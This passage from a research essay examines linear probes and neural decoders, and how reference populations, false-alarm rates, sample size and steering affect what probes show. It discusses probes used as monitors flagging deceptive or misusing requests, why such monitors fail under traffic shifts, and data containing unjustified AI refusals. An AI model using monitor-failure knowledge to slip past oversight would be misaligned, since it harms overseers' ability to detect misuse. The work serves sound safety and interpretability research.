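The same problem arises when a probe monitors an AI model by scoring every request and flagging those above a threshold. The reference population is then the model's ordinary traffic, which usually includes far more kinds of input than a training set. If the threshold is set halfway between the average scores of two training sets, such as honest and deceptive answers, its false-alarm rate on this traffic is unknown.

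A developer can instead score a large sample of ordinary requests and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. Tyagi and Heimersheim used such a threshold for their spam probes. Because the threshold depends only on ordinary requests, a developer can set it even with very few examples of misuse. But it keeps the false-alarm rate near 1% only for traffic similar to the sample.

Suppose scores on ordinary requests are normally distributed, and a new kind of harmless request has the same spread but a higher average. The false-alarm rate then rises quickly.

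| Threshold set to flag | New average 1 standard deviation higher | New average 2 standard deviations higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ordinary requests | 9% | 37% |
| 0.1% of ordinary requests | 1.8% | 14% |

The stricter threshold always gives fewer false alarms, but a shift multiplies them by a larger factor. A shift of two standard deviations makes false alarms 37 times as common at the looser threshold and 138 times as common at the stricter one.

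A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of requests come from people defending computer systems, and a probe for cyberattacks wrongly flags 37% of these but only 0.3% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, which looks acceptable. If the developer then offers the model to security companies and the defenders' share rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 4% even though the probe hasn't changed. Measuring false alarms separately for each kind of input, as Kramár and colleagues did, would help reveal this problem.

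Prevalence matters even more for monitors than for pain signatures, because serious misuse is probably rare. If one request in 10,000 is for help with an attack, a million requests include 100 such cases. A probe that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless requests raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 90% of misuse, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

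If a probe flags none of N harmless requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/N. To show that the rate is below 0.009%, a developer would therefore need about 33,000 harmless requests from the traffic that the monitor will face, with no false alarms.

Another option is to run a second check on the flagged requests. If it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 81 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about 45% are correct. But if both checks make the same mistakes, the second will remove far fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

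## Whether the neuroscience controls carry over to interpretability probes

Pain signatures and misuse monitors raise false alarms for the same reasons, which suggests that other lessons from neural decoding may apply to probes too. The argument is an analogy:

1. Neuroscientists and AI researchers fit the same kind of decoder.
2. The reference population affects the fitted direction in the same way in both fields.
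3. The neuroscience controls detect or reduce this effect.
4. The same controls should therefore work for probes.

The first premise is nearly true, although some newer probes are only partly linear. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) used probes that compute a weighted sum for each token and then average the sums with unequal weights. The formulas for a single direction therefore apply to each token's sum but not to the whole probe.

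The second premise follows from algebra, because m_C − m_R contains the reference average whether the numbers are spike counts or activations. The third premise is the weakest. Matching controls only for the properties a researcher thought of, a permutation test doesn't check the choice of reference, and most held-out tests change both the concept inputs and the reference inputs. Only tests on new kinds of non-concept input, such as those of the pain signature, directly address the dependence on the reference.

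Ivanova and colleagues used neuroscience to guide probe design, but they discussed only whether to fit a decoder or an encoding model and how complex to make it. No published study seems to have used neural-decoding controls to choose a probe's non-concept inputs. The case for applying these controls to probes therefore rests on argument and a few partial tests.

### Partial tests of the transfer

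In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the cross-condition test to language models. They used a text version of a task like the one Bernardi and colleagues gave their monkeys. On each trial, the model received one of four nonsense words, answered "left" or "right", and was told whether it had won $25, $5 or nothing. From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning.

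In some sessions, the model inferred the reversal from a single error. In these sessions, a decoder trained to distinguish the two sets of rules using one pair of words was 85% accurate on another pair, compared with 75% in the other sessions. Zeng and Wang also found that the directions for different words had an average cosine of about 0.50 in the first group and 0.41 in the second. A cosine of 0.50 corresponds to 60 degrees, so decoders can transfer well in language models even when the angles between directions are large, as the calculation for neural decoders predicted.

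The task had a small, complete set of conditions, which ordinary text lacks. It also had no reference population in the sense needed here, because each comparison was between two sets of rules.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) combines a held-out test with a form of matching. It trains a truth probe on statements about all but one of several mathematical structures, then tests it on the remaining one. It also compares true and false statements about a single object, so identifying the object cannot help tell them apart. However, leaving out a structure removes both its true and its false statements from training.

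One of Checkervarty's experiments comes closer to a reference shift. The concept was following the user's instruction, and the test data contained six kinds of conversation, each with a different failure. In one kind the bad replies were unjustified refusals, and in another they embellished a text. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others typically had an AUC of 0.80 on conversations that language models had written for the study, but only 0.59 on conversations from existing datasets. A probe that can distinguish compliance from one kind of failure may therefore barely distinguish it from another. However, the conversations came from different sources, so the compliant replies changed too.

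### Easier experiments

Some differences between brains and AI models make the controls easier to use on probes. An animal can view only a limited number of pictures in a session, and an electrode may lose a cell before the experiment ends. A model has repeatable activations and readable units, and it can process as many new inputs as a researcher can supply. Checkervarty had four language models each write 600 conversations for each of three concepts under each of two sets of instructions, or 14,400 in all.

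Researchers can also change a model's internal activity precisely and observe the effect. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of neuroscience methods for studying AI models, argues that this avoids some of the problems neuroscientists face in interpreting decoders, but adds that probes still pick up features that merely accompany the target. When Zeng and Wang trained models to make their directions more parallel, the share of sessions in which the models worked out the reversal rose from 16% to 43%. This is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry matters, although the training may have changed other things too.

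### Thousands of dimensions and few examples

A probe usually has far more dimensions than examples, unlike a recording of 100 cells over several hundred trials. With 200 examples in a layer of 4,096 units, there are at least 3,898 dimensions along which no example differs from the average of its class.

Sadeghi and Becker show that as the added constant λ shrinks toward zero, the linear discriminant's direction becomes the part of the difference of means that lies in those unused dimensions. All concept examples in the training data then get one score, and all reference examples get another. This separation looks perfect, but new examples will not all fall on these two scores. The reference examples help determine which dimensions are unused, so another reference sample from the same population can change the direction.

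Logistic regression has a related weakness. When the classes are perfectly separable and the penalty is very small, its direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. The examples nearest the boundary determine this direction, so it can depend on a few reference texts.

The second premise therefore holds as a formula, but the particular reference sample matters more for probes than for most neural decoders. Sampling alone could explain a large angle, so a comparison with fresh samples of the same population is also more important for probes. A stronger penalty reduces this dependence on the sample.

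### Open-ended text and its writers

Shi and colleagues could describe every picture in their experiment with the same 60 numbers. Text has no comparable agreed description, since it varies in topic, length, language, format, purpose and register (the style suited to a particular audience). *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical statements in textbook style and tests them on new facts in every register. This held-out test is useful, but it covers only one of many kinds of variation, and a researcher's list of reference populations may omit the one that matters most.

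Some contrasts also change several things at once. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gets a reasoning direction by comparing questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, with questions from TriviaQA, which require recalling one. The two datasets are likely to differ in wording and topics too, since they have different origins. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting word lists automatically, describes a cruder failure in which one list contains only nouns and the other prose definitions.

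*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) instead treats the contrast as specifying the feature, so comparing "she" with "he" in a sentence specifies a different feature from comparing "she" with every other suitable word. On this view, a reference shift changes the question rather than exposing a mistake. This is reasonable for a separation claim, but the feature's name should then mention the contrast. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts from pairs of stories about a concept and its antagonist, so by this standard each vector's name should include both the concept and the antagonist.

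Language models often write the non-concept texts. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's system, an AI agent writes new text pairs and rebuilds the probe every time someone asks about a concept. Two requests for the same concept can therefore use different references, even though the agent is told to make each pair differ only in the concept.

Checkervarty's results suggest that such texts can make a held-out test too easy. The table gives the typical AUC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

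| Concept | Conversations written for the study by language models | Conversations from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer was better among the generated conversations for all three concepts, possibly because a language model uses the same stylistic cues for a concept in every kind of conversation. The existing conversations may instead have been more varied or harder to classify. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain why the high-stakes probes transferred worse among existing conversations, since that pool was about three times as large as a generated set.

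One precaution is to have a single language model write all the examples from the same prompt and shared sentence templates, as in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). This should make the two classes similar in style. A second precaution is to use different model families for the training and test sets. *CG-Probes* (2026) did this for probes of patients' medical questions, with one family generating the synthetic training examples and a model from another selecting the test questions. Different models may still write in similar styles, so the stronger safeguard in *CG-Probes* is that its test set consists of real patients' questions that clinicians graded.

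### Decodability and representation

A decoder that passes all of these controls may still not reveal what a system represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the "decoder's dictum", the claim that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information and has a function in the system because of that information.

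They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum in four steps. Decoding shows that the activity carries information about the stimulus. If a group of cells represents something, other parts of the brain must be able to read it. Those parts probably read it with something like a weighted sum. A linear decoder also computes a weighted sum, so the brain can presumably read and use whatever the decoder can read.

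Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step because linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the brain uses it. In one set of brain scans, for example, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

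The choice of reference matters more under this argument, because a decoder can use only the differences between its two sets. The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) likewise warns that a classifier will probably use any unintended difference between conditions.

The motion example counts against defending decoding by trusting only results with high accuracy. Low accuracy is also poor evidence that information is absent. Decoders applied to scans of macaques' anterior face patches could not identify individual faces, although single-cell recordings show that these patches strongly represent identity.

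A better reply links decoding to behavior. In one experiment, decoders could identify an object's shape category from activity in the lateral occipital cortex when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Decoding accuracy in earlier visual areas did not differ between correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that people relied on the later region. Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but not proof, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer to test a psychological model of how people use the activity. For example, if the decoder's boundary reflects how people decide, people should respond faster when the activity lies farther from that boundary, and two studies found that they do.

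*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) attributes errors to careless interpretation rather than to decoding itself. A signal can be useless in an encoding model but useful in a decoder, like the second cell in the comparison with reference B, which only cancelled noise. Fitting both kinds of model is worthwhile because the two results together can help show how the signals are related, but they do not show that the brain uses the information the decoder extracts.

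Most accounts of representation require that the system use the representation, although they differ on how specific a claim must be. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) argues that it is meaningless to talk of a representation without naming the brain mechanisms that use it and their task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that ties each claim about a language model to a task, and objects that this makes the claims less general. Tying a claim to one reference population also makes it less general, but easier to test.

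### Probing and steering

Researchers can test whether an AI model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best for steering. They compared directions ranging from the difference of means to one with a nearly full correction for covariance. Stronger steering changes more of a model's behavior, so they set the strength for each direction to alter the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

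For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction differed from the best probe in all three models. It was closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective, and a direction between them was 27–56% more effective. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The choice of texts therefore affects conclusions about steering as well as probing.

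These results support Ritchie and colleagues' argument, since a direction can be excellent for detection but have little effect on the model's answers. Successful steering is better evidence than detection that the model uses something along a direction, but it does not show what that is. Suppose a concept adds a vector v to the model's activity, and the concept texts also differ from the reference texts in format, which adds b. The difference of means is then v + b, so a push along it includes a push along v. If v and b are perpendicular and equally long, the push moves the activity 71% as far along v as an equally long push along v alone. Steering could therefore work well even if format contributes as much to the direction as the concept does.

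Steering along the "unknown" direction made the three models decline 18–44 percentage points more of the questions that they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text added only 1–9 points. But the models had declined most of the "unknown" questions, so more declining is expected whether the direction represents a lack of knowledge or only a tendency to decline.

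Several directions may also steer equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors from seven types of training prompt, using 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality. Different prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behavior, but the directions performed similarly overall. Two directions with a low cosine similarity may therefore have similar effects, and a direction that steers successfully may not be the only one for its concept.

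Intervention can test whether a model uses the decoded information, but the direction still depends on the reference set that the researcher used to obtain it.

### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal that combines the controls from both fields. No published study seems to have run all of it.

1. Fix the concept set, the layer, the token, the fitting method and its penalty. Set aside some concept inputs for testing.
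2. Choose several reference populations that cover the intended use, including some texts that language models did not write.
3. Fit a direction against each population separately. Compare the cosines between these directions with the cosines between directions fitted to separate samples of one population.
4. Plant a known direction in other activations, and check whether the same procedure recovers it.
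5. Leave out each population in turn, fit the probe to the others, fix the threshold, and measure the share of left-out inputs that it flags.

The layer has to stay fixed because a concept's direction can change greatly between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of the range it tracks. Estimation error alone would have given a cosine of about 0.970.

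In the third step, every fit should use the same concept examples. Suppose that the true distance between the concept and reference averages is D, and that a researcher uses n concept examples and N reference examples. With many dimensions, the cosine between two differences of means fitted to separate samples of one population is approximately

(D² + trace(S_C)/n) / (D² + trace(S_C)/n + trace(S_R)/N)

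With 4,096 independent units of variance 1, D = 4 and 100 examples of each kind, the cosine is 0.58. If the researcher also draws new concept examples for each fit, the term trace(S_C)/n disappears from the numerator and the cosine falls to 0.16. Using 0.16 as the baseline would make a real reference shift look like sampling error. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer dimensions, so the cosines are usually higher, but the baseline still has to be computed from fits that share the same concept examples.

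The fourth step is a positive control. The researcher takes texts of another kind, with average activity m_H, adds a fixed vector u to their activations, and treats them as the concept set. The vector should be about as long as the real concept's distance from the references. Against a reference population with average m_k, the difference of means is

u + (m_H − m_k)

Suppose that u has length 10, that the gaps between the host texts and two reference populations each have length 5, and that all three vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each fitted direction then lies 27 degrees from u, and the two fitted directions lie 37 degrees apart, although the planted concept has only one direction. Finding a 37-degree angle between two fitted directions for a real concept would therefore be weak evidence that the concept has more than one direction.

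If the procedure cannot recover the planted vector u, disagreement between the real directions is weak evidence about the concept. The case against a single direction is much stronger if the procedure recovers u closely against every population but gives widely different directions for the real concept. Planting a vector doesn't show how a model turns text into activations, so a researcher could also plant a feature in the inputs, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps.

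A claim that the model represents the concept also needs a steering test with suitable controls. Random directions are a weak control in a space with thousands of dimensions, because they barely overlap with any particular direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing a random direction reduced the separation between classes by 0.07%, compared with 66% for the concept direction. A direction for something that accompanies the concept, such as its format or topic, would be a stronger control.

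| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity separates the concept from one reference population | Accuracy on new samples of both is well above the level for shuffled labels | Accuracy is close to that level |
| The probe detects the concept | At a fixed threshold, it catches most new concept inputs and rarely flags any left-out population | It often flags a population within the intended use |
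| The model represents the concept along this direction | The probe also passes the detection test, its direction is about as stable as a planted one, and steering along it beats the harder controls | The direction changes far more than a planted one, or steering works no better than the controls |

Mixed results are likely. If the directions differ but every probe rejects its left-out population, the probes may be good detectors even though none has found a unique direction for the concept. If the directions agree but a probe flags a left-out population, the AUC can show whether the problem is the threshold or the axis. If steering works but the detection test fails, the model probably uses something along the direction, but the concept's name may not describe it correctly.
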